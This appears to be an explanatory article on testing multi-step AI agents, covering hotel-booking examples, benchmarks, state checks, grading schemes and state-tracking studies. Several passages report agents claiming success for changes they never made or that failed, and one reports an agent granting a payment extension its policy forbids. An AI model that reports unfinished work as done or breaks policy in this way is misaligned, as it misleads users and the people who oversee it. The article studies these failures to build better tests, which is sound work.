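# Testing whether AI agents keep context and recover from surprises in multi-step tasks

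## What a multi-step agent test is, and how it differs from a single-question test

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result, and then chooses the next action. A tool is any function the model can call by writing its name and arguments, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. A multi-step agent test gives an agent a task that takes several actions, lets it work until it stops, and then examines its actions and their end result.

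Single-question tests are older and simpler. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and a grader compares the answer with a key. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this as the main method for earlier language models and notes that multi-turn tests have become steadily more common since.

### A hotel booking, step by step

A guest writes to a hotel's support agent. She has a room booked from 14 to 16 May and wants to arrive a day later but still stay two nights. She gives her booking reference and says she needs a ground-floor room because her father uses a wheelchair. A smooth exchange might go like this.

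| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | What changes in the hotel's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the reservation | Room 12, ground floor, 14–16 May, €240 | Nothing |
| 2 | Reads the change policy | Changes allowed until 48 hours before arrival; the guest must agree to the new price first | Nothing |
| 3 | Searches for free rooms, 15–17 May | Room 9, ground floor, €260; room 31, third floor, €230 | Nothing |
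| 4 | Offers the guest room 9 at €260 | "Yes, please" | Nothing |
| 5 | Updates the reservation | Confirmation | The booking moves to room 9 and the new dates; room 12 becomes free |

The example is invented, but it follows a pattern in ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues built to test agents (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026). The 104 travel and hotel tasks take between 4 and 19 actions each. GPT-5.4 did best on these, completing 68% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5 did best across all 507 tasks but completed 50% of its attempts at the travel and hotel tasks.

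The environment consists of the booking database, the policy document, the list of free rooms and the guest. Its state is everything that is true of it at a given moment, including what the agent can't see. In a test, the guest is usually a simulated user, a second language model with instructions about what the guest wants.

A language model on its own only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out its requests. The harness gives the model its tools, runs its actions and controls what stays in its context, the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. *Agent Evaluation*, Wolfe's guide for practitioners, describes the mechanics. At step 3, the context holds the agent's instructions, the guest's message, the reservation and the policy. The model writes some reasoning and then a call to the room search with two dates. The harness stops the model at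 the end of the call, runs the search, adds the list of rooms to the context and restarts the model. The model then has to connect a line in the list with a remark in the guest's first message, or it will offer the cheaper room on the third floor.

A run is one attempt at one task from a fresh start, and its trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and their results. The context can be much shorter than the trajectory. Wolfe explains that models recall what is in the context less accurately as it fills up, so harnesses summarise the conversation, delete old tool results or have the agent keep notes in a file. If a summary leaves out the wheelchair, the model can't know about it at step 3. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic insists. In *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) criticise most agent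 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method) for not separating the effects of the two, which makes it unclear whether an improvement came from the model or the harness.

### Why the agent sees only part of the state

The agent sees only what its queries to the hotel's database return. Other guests' bookings, a maintenance note on room 9 and a price rise due at midnight are all part of the state, but each enters the context only if a tool result includes it. The guest's wishes are also partly hidden, since people seldom mention everything in their first message. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) deliberately built both kinds of hidden information into *τ-bench*, a test of airline and shop agents. The agent and the simulated user can reach the database only through the agent's tool calls, which the simulated user cannot see.

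Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) explain in *TextWorld* why text adventure games are difficult. When a player finds a locked blue chest, the right move depends on whether she saw or picked up a blue key some rooms ago. The description of the current room doesn't include this, so she has to keep track of everything she has read so far.

The usual formal model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the environment is in state *s*ₜ. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ, a transition rule turns *s*ₜ into *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ₊₁ that reveals some of the new state and seldom all of it. Its choice can rest only on the history

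*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

and never on *s*ₜ itself. State tracking means keeping a correct picture of *s*ₜ on the strength of *h*ₜ, or of whatever part of *h*ₜ the harness has left in the context. An agent can be wrong about room 9 because it never searched, because the harness deleted the search result, or because someone else booked the room a minute after the search.

### What changes when one question becomes many actions

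In a single-question test, the examiner writes the whole input, whereas in a multi-step test much of the input comes from the agent's own actions and their results. If the agent types April instead of May at step 3, the harness returns a list of rooms for April. That list stays in the context for the rest of the run and looks as reliable as any other result. Two agents given the same task also stop facing the same test after the first action or two, because each sees the results of its own choices.

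Those choices also change the agent's environment. Step 5 releases room 12, and if another guest takes it, the agent cannot simply undo the update. Some tests of multi-step work leave out such effects. Yehudai and colleagues describe static environments, such as the original Mind2Web, where an agent looks at recorded website visits and predicts the next click. These tests are easy to scale up, but a wrong click doesn't affect what the agent sees next, so errors cannot build on one another.

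In a live environment, an early mistake can affect later steps. Suppose the agent misreads the booking reference and pulls up a different guest. The price, the policy for that rate and the final update will then all concern the wrong person. But the agent may notice at step 4 that the name does not match, look the booking up again, and lose only a little time. Because the same early mistake can make a run fail or have no effect on the result, testers have to measure how fast errors compound as tasks get longer.

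There are also many correct ways to complete a multi-step task. The agent could read the policy before it looks up the booking, or repeat a search that timed out. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an account of the system behind ThinkingBox-Bench, warns that a test which requires one order of tool calls will reject good work. Test writers also do not foresee every valid solution. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking task from the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one, but the test counted the run as a failure.

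A single-question test grades the text of the answer, but an agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed a task. Microsoft gives the example of a guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent collects the reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field in the booking is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. Agent tests therefore commonly use a final-state check, a program that inspects the environment after the run.

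Multi-step tests also take more computation than single-question tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) estimate that the 1,091 problems in *AgentBench*, an early collection of agent tests, require about 13,000 model calls, roughly as many as MMLU, a very large multiple-choice exam for language models. That is about twelve calls per problem, while an exam question can take one. Calls also grow longer if a harness resends the full history each time. Ten steps that each add 500 words produce 5,000 words of history, but the model processes 27,500 words in total. Testers have to repeat each task as well, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

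### Keeping context and adapting are separate abilities

In a variation of the hotel example, the only change is that the update at step 5 fails because someone else has just taken room 9. A new search would show two rooms left: room 31 on the third floor at €230 and room 14 on the ground floor at €275.

One agent keeps track of the dates, the wheelchair and the price limit the guest agreed to. But when its update request returns an error, it sends the same request three more times, gets the same error each time, and then tells the guest that everything is settled. It kept the context but failed to adapt. A second agent responds to the error by searching again, offers room 31 as a cheaper alternative, and books it when the guest agrees. This agent recovered from the error but lost track of the wheelchair, so the guest's father cannot reach his bed. An agent with both abilities offers room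 14 and asks the guest to agree again, because the room costs €275 and the guest had approved only €260.

The first agent passes if nothing goes wrong during the test, and the second passes if the guest never mentions the ground floor. To distinguish both agents from a good one, a test must include an early fact that matters later and an event that disrupts the plan.

An overall failure rate does not separate failures to keep context from failures to recover from surprises. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their most visible symptom and found that, averaged over 14 models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup in 80% of them. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked. Much of this is probably a failure to adapt, but a lookup can also fail because the agent has garbled the booking reference, which is not as clean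 a test of recovery as a lookup that fails because the service is down.

So it matters what counts as an unexpected outcome. Here it means a result or event that the agent's context gave good reason not to predict, and that bears on what the agent should do next. In the hotel it could take any of these forms:

- an explicit fault, which announces itself: the room search times out or returns an error message;
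- a silent fault, which looks like a normal result and is wrong: the update returns a confirmation but the record has not changed;
- a correct answer that blocks the plan: the hotel has no free rooms on 15 May;
- a change from outside: another guest takes room 9, or this one decides to stay three nights.

Whether an event counts as a surprise depends on what the agent could already have known. Suppose the agent reads at step 2 that bookings can't be changed within 48 hours of arrival, then tries to change one the day before the stay and the system refuses. This run counts as a failure to keep context rather than a surprise, because the agent lost track of a policy it had already read.

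### Early history, 2018 to 2024

The scores in this part come from models that later ones have long overtaken. They are here for the history.

TextWorld, which Côté and colleagues released in 2018, generates text adventure games and lets researchers set the number of rooms, the length of the quest and how much of the state the player sees. Because the software builds each game, it also has a complete record of the hidden state, which researchers can compare with what the player has been able to read.

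Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, used TextWorld to build household chores, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. Their agent had trouble both keeping context and recovering from surprises. It received only the result of its last action and a description of its current location, so they added a memory that carried information from step to step and a queue of recent observations. When an action failed, the agent saw only "Nothing happens" and tended to try the same thing again, so they made it generate alternative commands after a failure. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still uses ALFWorld.

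Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, simulated an online shop with 1.18 million real products, where an agent had to search, compare, go back and buy something that matched a written request. Their best model succeeded 29% of the time and human experts 59%. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments, from a computer's command line to a card game, and named poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following as the main obstacles. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working websites of four kinds and wrote 812 tasks for them, which they scored by whether the agent achieved the goal, not by whether it clicked in a set order. The best agent, built on GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. The team hypothesized that the agent lacked active exploration and the ability to recover from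 failure.

In all of these tests, the agent got its full instructions at the start. τ-bench, in 2024, added a policy document that the agent must obey and a simulated customer who reveals information during the conversation. It also repeated each task to check whether the agent succeeded consistently. In a single run, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task in all eight of eight runs (pass^8) was only about 25%.

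Later versions of the benchmark added a telephone-support setting in which the customer also has tools, and the agent must guide the customer in using them. The benchmark has been revised, but according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, it still contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no single correct outcome, and its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

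## Building a test environment and checking what the agent left behind

A test of the hotel agent needs much more than the guest's first message. Someone has to decide what the booking system contains when the run begins, what the agent can do there, how the guest will answer, and what the records must look like at the end. ThinkingBox, the system that runs ThinkingBox-Bench, keeps these decisions together in one specification per task. Li and colleagues write it as

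*x* = (*b*₀, *g*, *T*, *U*, *C*)

where *b*₀ is the starting content of the databases, *g* the user's goal, *T* the tools, *U* the rules for the simulated user and *C* a list of checks. The agent receives the tools, the company's policy and the user's opening message. It never sees the checks.

### Records, tools and policy

The builder starts with the records. The hotel part of ThinkingBox-Bench has 98 rows in 17 tables, few enough for a person to read through, but they have to agree with one another. If a booking is for room 12 from 14 to 16 May, the room calendar must show that room as occupied on those dates. The records also need to include relevant past events. In the task where a guest asks for a quiet room, the database already holds an open support ticket about the same request, so an agent that opens another one leaves a duplicate.

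The date is also part of the starting state. The hotel in the example allows changes until 48 hours before arrival, so if the test used the real date, the right answer would change after 12 May. Li and colleagues give the agent a fixed date and time.

The hotel agent in ThinkingBox-Bench has 28 tools that read records and 10 that change them. When a call fails, the harness passes the error to the agent without repairing anything. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone with 34 tools, some of which depend on settings that the user never mentions. Sending a text message fails if mobile service is off, and switching it on fails if the phone is in low-battery mode. The agent has to work this out from the errors or from general knowledge of phones.

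Testing on a real service is awkward because its data changes from day to day and messages from one run are still there for the next. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) therefore copied the programming interfaces of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and had agents write code that called the copies. Each copy only has to return the same answers as the original to the kinds of request that the 224 tasks involve, and the team compared the two with automated tests.

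The policy document tells the agent which of the available actions it may take. The one for the hotel tasks is 3,684 words long. The tools should allow more than the policy does, because if the booking system refused every forbidden change, testers couldn't distinguish an agent that follows the rules from one that ignores them. In the hotel example, the update tool will change the booking whether or not the guest has agreed to the new price.

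### Scripting the guest

A simulated user needs an opening message, a list of private facts and rules for releasing them. In the smooth exchange described earlier, the guest gave her booking reference and mentioned her father's wheelchair at once. The builder could move the reference to the private list to test whether the agent asks for it. Moving the wheelchair there would be less fair if the policy doesn't tell the agent to ask about access needs, because the agent could then offer room 31, and the guest could accept it, without the agent breaking any rule.

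ThinkingBox replays the user's opening message word for word. GPT-5.4-mini then plays the user, writing every later reply from the private facts and the visible conversation. It has no tools and no access to the agent's tool calls or the database. Its prompt tells it to copy names, dates and numbers exactly, to answer only what the agent asked, and to reply "I don't know" if it can't answer any part of the question. In one shop task, the agent asks for an email address and the user replies "I don't know". The agent then asks for an order number, which the user does have. The user's wording varies from run to run, so 20 runs of one task produce slightly different conversations.

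Lu and colleagues first gave their simulated user only its goal. It invented details and couldn't determine whether the agent had finished because it had no description of a correct result. They then added a statement of what the user knows and doesn't know, along with a few example conversations. Invented information fell from 12.4% to 7.0% of conversations, and failures to follow instructions fell from 6.2% to 0.8%.

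In ToolSandbox, the simulated user ends the conversation, so a mistake by that user can cut a good run short. In ThinkingBox, the agent ends it, and stopping too early counts against the agent. If the agent never stops, the harness ends the run after ten follow-up messages from the user.

Li and colleagues designed their simulated user to be cooperative. It doesn't misremember its booking, change its mind or lose patience, so the pass rates measure how often agents succeed with an unusually easy customer.

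### Writing the hidden checks

After the conversation, the harness extracts the side effects, which are the lasting changes to the records:

*e* = Δₓ(*s*₀, *s*ₙ, *ρ*)

Here *s*₀ and *s*ₙ are the states at the start and end of the run, *ρ* is the trajectory, and Δₓ is the extraction procedure for task *x*. Each check *c*ᵢ looks at the final state, the side effects and, where necessary, the agent's last message, and returns 1 or 0. The verdict is the product

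*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

A single zero makes the product zero, so a run passes only if every check passes.

In all 507 tasks, the main check compares the whole final database with an expected version that the builders prepared in advance. It first compares the two databases' hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents. If the hashes differ, it lists any wrong fields, missing rows and extra rows.

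The quiet-room task begins with an empty list of special requests and an open ticket. At the end, the list must contain the request and the ticket must be solved, with the right resolution recorded. Checking this end state catches the agent in Microsoft's example, which confirmed the request to the guest but left the list empty. The hotel must also tell guests that it can't guarantee a quiet room. No database field records whether it did, so Microsoft uses a language model to judge only that requirement.

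Free text is hard to check by exact comparison. The test code in Microsoft's post checks for a request for a quiet room "away from elevators and ice machines". In a run that Li and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.4 entered just "quiet room" for the same booking number. Their checks passed this entry, but the code in Microsoft's post would have failed it. A builder has to decide in advance how much of such a phrase the check should require.

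Only 30 of the 507 tasks have a check on the agent's last message. In the other 477, an agent can make the right change, tell the user something false about it, and still pass. Li and colleagues accepted this so that most verdicts wouldn't depend on a judge whose decisions vary. Before accepting a task, reviewers also confirmed that it had a clear solution, that an agent that did nothing would fail, and that the environment reset to the same starting state.

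### Keeping runs apart

Suppose two runs of the hotel test share a database. The first agent moves the booking to room 9. The second finds the guest already in room 9 on the right dates, reports that everything is in order, and passes without doing anything. If the second run instead involves a different guest who also needs a ground-floor room, the task has become impossible, and an agent that correctly says so fails the test. When both runs happen at the same time, one agent's changes can be mistaken for the other's side effects.

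If runs of the same task shared data, scores would depend on the order in which the runs finished, and repeating a task would no longer measure the agent's consistency. Li and colleagues therefore do not let these runs share database rows, stored tool data or side effects. For every run, ThinkingBox starts new tool processes, loads the original records and shuts the processes down afterwards, even if the run crashes. Agent-Diff gives each run its own section of a database and copies all the tables immediately before and after the agent works.

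Tools that call outside services can still cause differences between runs. Some of ToolSandbox's tools, such as the weather search, use live web services, and Lu and colleagues say this limits how well others can reproduce their results.

### Runs that end well and still fail

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to measure how many would look complete to a less thorough grader. In 85%, the agent closed the conversation properly, with a final message that asked no further question. In 81%, it had also called at least one tool that changes records. In 67%, it met both conditions and its last tool result contained no explicit error.

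In 78% of the failed runs, at least one database field had a wrong value. In 43% there was an unwanted change, and in 25% a required change was missing. Many runs had more than one of these faults.

One of the insurance runs shows how this happens. A customer asks for more time to pay $210. The agent confirms her identity and looks up her payment history, which shows two extensions in the past year, the most her customer tier allows. It grants a third, which breaks the policy even though every call in the run is valid. The billing tool reports success, and the agent closes the ticket and tells her the new due date.

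Such wrong updates are the main problem in about 10% of failed runs, averaged over 14 models. Another 7% have incomplete or contradictory endings, and in 3% the agent never attempted the required change. The remaining 80% are the unrecovered tool problems described earlier. Li and colleagues assign these categories in a fixed order, starting with tool problems, so a run with both an unrecovered tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool failure. This makes wrong updates look rarer than they are.

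The weaker graders in this comparison were deliberately limited to checking how a run ended and whether the agent called a state-changing tool. The 81% applies only to graders of this kind. It doesn't measure how well a careful reader of whole trajectories would do, and such a reader could have noticed the third extension in the insurance run.

### Four ways to grade a run

The oldest of these methods compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. As described earlier, this method rejects good work done in a different order. It can also wrongly accept a run that makes the right calls in the right order if one of those calls had no effect.

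Comparing states avoids both errors, since it doesn't matter how the agent got there. But a check that looks only at the target record misses damage elsewhere. Pysklo and colleagues make this criticism of τ-bench, which compares the final database with an annotated goal. (Lu and colleagues describe τ-bench as requiring one fixed sequence of actions, but both Pysklo and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe it as comparing database states.)

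Agent-Diff sorts all changes into added, deleted and updated records, and checks them against a list of assertions for each task. For example, one task asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correct copy, so it has one assertion about a deletion and one about an update. Any change not covered by an assertion gives the task a score of zero, unless it is on a list of harmless changes, such as automatic timestamps.

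AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, uses a similar approach for 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, including email, shopping and payments. AppWorld runs hand-written assertions on the final database, according to *ProST* (2025). Li and colleagues say AppWorld accepts alternative solutions and still detects unintended changes.

State comparison misses misconduct that leaves no trace in the records, such as changing a booking before the guest has agreed or giving her false information afterwards. It also marks a good result as a failure if the builder did not foresee it. Li and colleagues allow one correct final state per task and leave out tasks with several defensible outcomes, so their benchmark tests little of the judgement those tasks need.

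ToolSandbox checks intermediate steps as well. Its builders define milestones, events that must happen, and arrange them in a partial order. To send a text message while mobile service is off, the agent must

1. switch the service on;
2. look up the contact, before or after step 1;
3. call the messaging tool with the correct details, after steps 1 and 2;
4. leave a message in the database with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

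For each milestone, a program finds the best-matching moment in the run and scores the match from 0 to 1. The run's score is the highest average that respects the order. A minefield is an event that must not happen, and any match with one reduces the whole score to zero:

score = (average milestone score) × (1 if no minefield matches, otherwise 0)

Minefields are mostly for tasks the agent can't complete because the builders have withheld a tool. For example, if the agent has no way to find out the current time, it must not calculate how long ago something happened.

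This method marks down or even rejects a sound solution that skips an expected step. For example, an agent that already knows the phone number loses credit for not looking it up. The method also gives too much credit to runs that make early progress and then fail, and it misses any harm the builder didn't list. It can also reward an agent for doing very little. Mistral-7B, a small model that averaged 30 out of 100 overall, scored 77 on the tasks with a withheld tool, while GPT-4o, the best model overall at the time, scored 42. Lu and colleagues call the weak models' high scores a side effect of seldom calling tools, which makes forbidden calls rare. They also found milestones slow to write because each set took detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions.

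A language-model judge can grade things that a database doesn't record, such as whether the agent explained a refusal. If the judge sees only the final message, it will accept a confident report of work the agent never did, and it may reject correct work that the agent described badly. Pysklo and colleagues warn that judges can give different verdicts on the same run and favour style over correctness. ThinkingBox limits the risk by asking its judge narrow yes-or-no questions and using ordinary code to check the records.

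### Grading three hotel runs

The hotel test needs eight checks. Room 9 is the only free ground-floor room, so only one booking is correct. Changing any record unrelated to the task is a forbidden side effect.

In run A, the agent reads the policy before looking up the booking, and its room search times out once. It repeats the search, offers room 9 at €260, gets the guest's agreement, updates the booking and reports the result. In run B, the agent does the same up to the guest's agreement and then reports the change without making it. In run C, the agent puts a temporary hold on room 31 while the guest is thinking. She chooses room 9, and the agent updates her booking correctly but does not release the hold.

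| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The booking is for 15–17 May | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. The booking is for room 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. The price on the booking is €260 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. The calendar shows room 9 as occupied on the new dates and releases room 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. The booking is still confirmed under its original reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. No other record is new, different or missing, apart from automatic timestamps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
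| 7. The guest agreed to €260, and no change to her booking came before that | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8. The last message gives the new dates, room and price | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of all checks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of checks passed | 8/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 |

Only run A passes. A grader that required the original order of tool calls would fail all three runs, including A. One that checked only the guest's booking would pass C, even though C left the hotel unable to sell room 31. A judge that read only the last message would pass all three. Milestones for the room search, the guest's agreement and the update would give A and C full marks and B two-thirds, unless the builder had defined a forgotten hold as a minefield.

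Check 7 is the only one that needs the trajectory, because an agent that changes the booking before asking the guest leaves the same records as one that asks first. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, since such checks can reject valid solutions. Here the policy requires the agent to ask first, so the check is justified, but it should test only whether the guest agreed before the update.

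### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

The case for all-or-nothing scoring is that the person who asked for the work needs all of it. Run B passes half its checks, but the guest still has the wrong dates. Under partial credit, an agent that refused to help would get a quarter of the marks for passing checks 5 and 6, because those checks only confirm that it broke nothing.

Multiplying the check scores also makes grading strict, and stricter when a task has more checks. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each check, it would pass a task with eight checks only 66% of the time, and one with sixteen checks 44% of the time. Real checks often fail together, since one missed update can cause several zeros, so the actual drop is usually smaller. Even so, two benchmarks with different numbers of checks can give quite different pass rates for the same quality of work.

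Partial credit is more informative than a pass rate for weak agents. Mistral-Large-3 passes under 5% of its runs on ThinkingBox-Bench, but we can't tell from that figure whether it usually fails at the first lookup or the last update. Li and colleagues note that the results of the separate checks can also serve as partial rewards in training.

Agent-Diff reports both pass rates and partial-credit scores, and the two rank models differently. Gemini 3 Flash completed 67% of its tasks and Grok 4.1 Fast 52%, but their partial-credit scores were almost equal, at 74 and 75 out of 100. The two measures also gave different results when Pysklo and colleagues gave agents documentation for the service they were using. The pass rate rose by 7 percentage points, a clear improvement, but the partial-credit score rose by 2.4 points, which was too uncertain to count as one. The team suggests that documentation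 helped agents finish simpler tasks but did less for long tasks, which have more assertions and so count for more in the partial-credit score.

Agent-Diff gives partial credit, but an agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions and deletes something it should have left alone scores 0 out of 10. Run C would therefore score zero, despite its seven passed checks.

Some researchers convert partial credit into a pass or fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. On the text-message task, reaching three of the four milestones gives 0.75, so a run could count as a success even if the agent never sent the message. It is safer to use the product of all checks as the main score and keep the individual results for diagnosis.

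## Testing whether the agent keeps track of state, facts and instructions

A hotel agent can lose track of a changing state, a fact or an instruction. It might offer room 9 after receiving a message that another guest has taken it. It might offer room 31 on the third floor because it no longer accounts for the wheelchair the guest mentioned once at the start. Or it might change the booking before the guest agrees to the price, even though the policy it read at step 2 forbids this.

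An agent can pass each of these tests without keeping the information it is being tested on. If it searches for free rooms again just before booking, it doesn't need to have tracked what happened to room 9. If the reservation has a note about the wheelchair, the agent sees the fact every time it opens the record. If the update tool rejects any change without the guest's consent, the agent can forget the rule and still comply with it. Checking again is good practice in a real hotel, but a test that allows it can't show whether the agent kept the information.

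### Following a state that changes

A task tests state tracking only if the right answer depends on all the earlier changes and no later message reveals the current state. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a running sum. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter English words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with the new total.

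The team wanted to test execution (carrying out a plan) separately from planning and knowledge. The model gets the knowledge from the dictionary and the plan from the words, so it only has to look up each word's number and add the numbers. In this invented example, *river* stands for 48, *apple* for 12, *chair* for −35 and *bread* for −7.

| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's answer | Is this update correct? | Is the run still free of errors? |
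|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 48 | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | apple | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | chair | 25 | 35 | No | No |
| 4 | river | 73 | 83 | Yes | No |
| 5 | bread | 66 | 76 | Yes | No |

The model makes one mistake, in turn 3, and every later total is wrong even though the model updates it correctly in turns 4 and 5. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two scores. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly at a given turn, whether or not that total was right. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. Checking only the final total wouldn't distinguish this run from one with a mistake in every turn.

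The tested models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

Turn accuracy fell along with task accuracy, so the models were getting worse at a kind of addition they had done almost perfectly at the start. If the chance of a mistake had stayed the same in every turn, only task accuracy would have fallen, because each turn adds another opportunity for error.

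### Separating long context from self-conditioning

In a normal run, the context grows longer and also accumulates the model's mistakes, so either could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they wrote themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

If all the earlier answers are correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the length. If accuracy is even lower at the same length when some of those answers are wrong, the further drop must come from the errors. The experiment showed both effects. Sinha and colleagues call the second one self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new errors when its context contains its own earlier ones.

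Larger models solved only the first problem. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of their context, and after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

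Turning on thinking mode, in which the model reasons before each answer, removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 models. At turn 100, they were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The team offers two explanations. These models were trained with rewards for correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. They also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may approach each turn afresh. In models without this training, prompting them to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and prompting them to check their own answers did not fully remove it. Deleting earlier history did reduce it.

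The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests that they added everything up again instead of updating their last total. They can do this because the dictionary and all the words so far are still in the context. The test then no longer shows whether a model can carry a total forward. To test that, a tester would have to remove the old words from the context and leave only the last total.

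The scores are now out of date. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Sinha and colleagues warn that doing well on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, though they also found self-conditioning in agents on ALFWorld and WebShop.

Self-conditioning is different from carrying an old mistake forward, which *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls history error accumulation. For example, an agent leaves a filter out of a database query and then reuses the resulting table as if it were correct. Every later step can be sound, like turns 4 and 5 in the running sum, and the result will still be wrong. Reasoning before each step won't necessarily help, because the agent may reason correctly from the wrong table.

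*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows up the running-sum test with Qwen3 models of the same sizes. At each step, the model writes down a counter that it must read back at the next step, and the experimenters insert other text into the context. The inserted text did far more harm to the counter than to the model's processing of the current step. The paper also describes work by Pai and Xian (2026), who had a model carry a state through 196 tool calls, each of which depended on the one before. They separated errors in the state from errors in arithmetic and found that the model lost its place in the sequence of rounds when it kept track of the round number only implicitly.

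Newer models still do worse when more stages depend on one another, although the evidence is less direct. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both run in the Claude Code harness, scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness declined least. The benchmark tests whether a model can write a program with many linked parts, which is not quite the same as following changes while it acts.

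### Working out the state from a long record

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a guessing game in which the agent has to keep track of more than the single number in a running sum. The environment hides one Pokémon, a video-game creature with attributes such as a type and numerical scores. In each round the agent searches a catalogue and guesses a creature. The reply shows which attributes match and whether the hidden creature's scores are higher or lower than the guessed one's. The agent has to combine the feedback from every round to know which creatures are still possible.

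A program generates these games by fixed rules, and the tested model reads the record and answers questions about it. Generating the games this way gives each question an exact answer and lets the team choose the length of the record, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). But the model takes no actions, so the benchmark measures how well it reconstructs a state from a finished record, not whether it would have made useful guesses.

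A model that knows a lot about Pokémon may recognise the creature from a few attributes without combining all the feedback. Fang and colleagues therefore made a second version that replaces all names and attributes with codes, such as "Item_84" for a creature. When asked which item fits the whole record, GPT-4.1 was right roughly 30–40% of the time on the shorter records with real names. With codes, almost every model scored close to zero on this question.

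Record length was a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-4.1 scored between 25% and 68% on four groups of questions, all about records of 128,000 tokens. Fang and colleagues counted how many tokens a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one answer. GPT-4.1's scores fell as this count rose, from about 540 tokens for the group with the highest score to about 11,400 for the group with the lowest. The evidence is limited to four groups and one model, but a tester should at least report how far apart the necessary facts are, as well as how long the context is.

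### When the state is a document

An agent that edits a file doesn't have to remember the file's contents, but any damage it does stays in the file for the next edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

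Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one case, the model splits the accounts of a non-profit organisation into separate files by type of expense, then has to merge them into one file in date order. If the model does both correctly, the result matches the original document, so nobody has to write a reference answer. A program compares the content of the two versions. In a recipe, for example, it treats 0.2 kg of butter as equal to 200 g, but lowers the score for 800 g.

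A model could get full marks by returning the document unchanged, so Laban and colleagues checked that models attempted the edits. They also excluded edits that only add material, because deleting the addition would be trivial.

The main experiment chains ten of these round trips, for 20 edits in total. The scores, out of 100, measure how much of the original content survived.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
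|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
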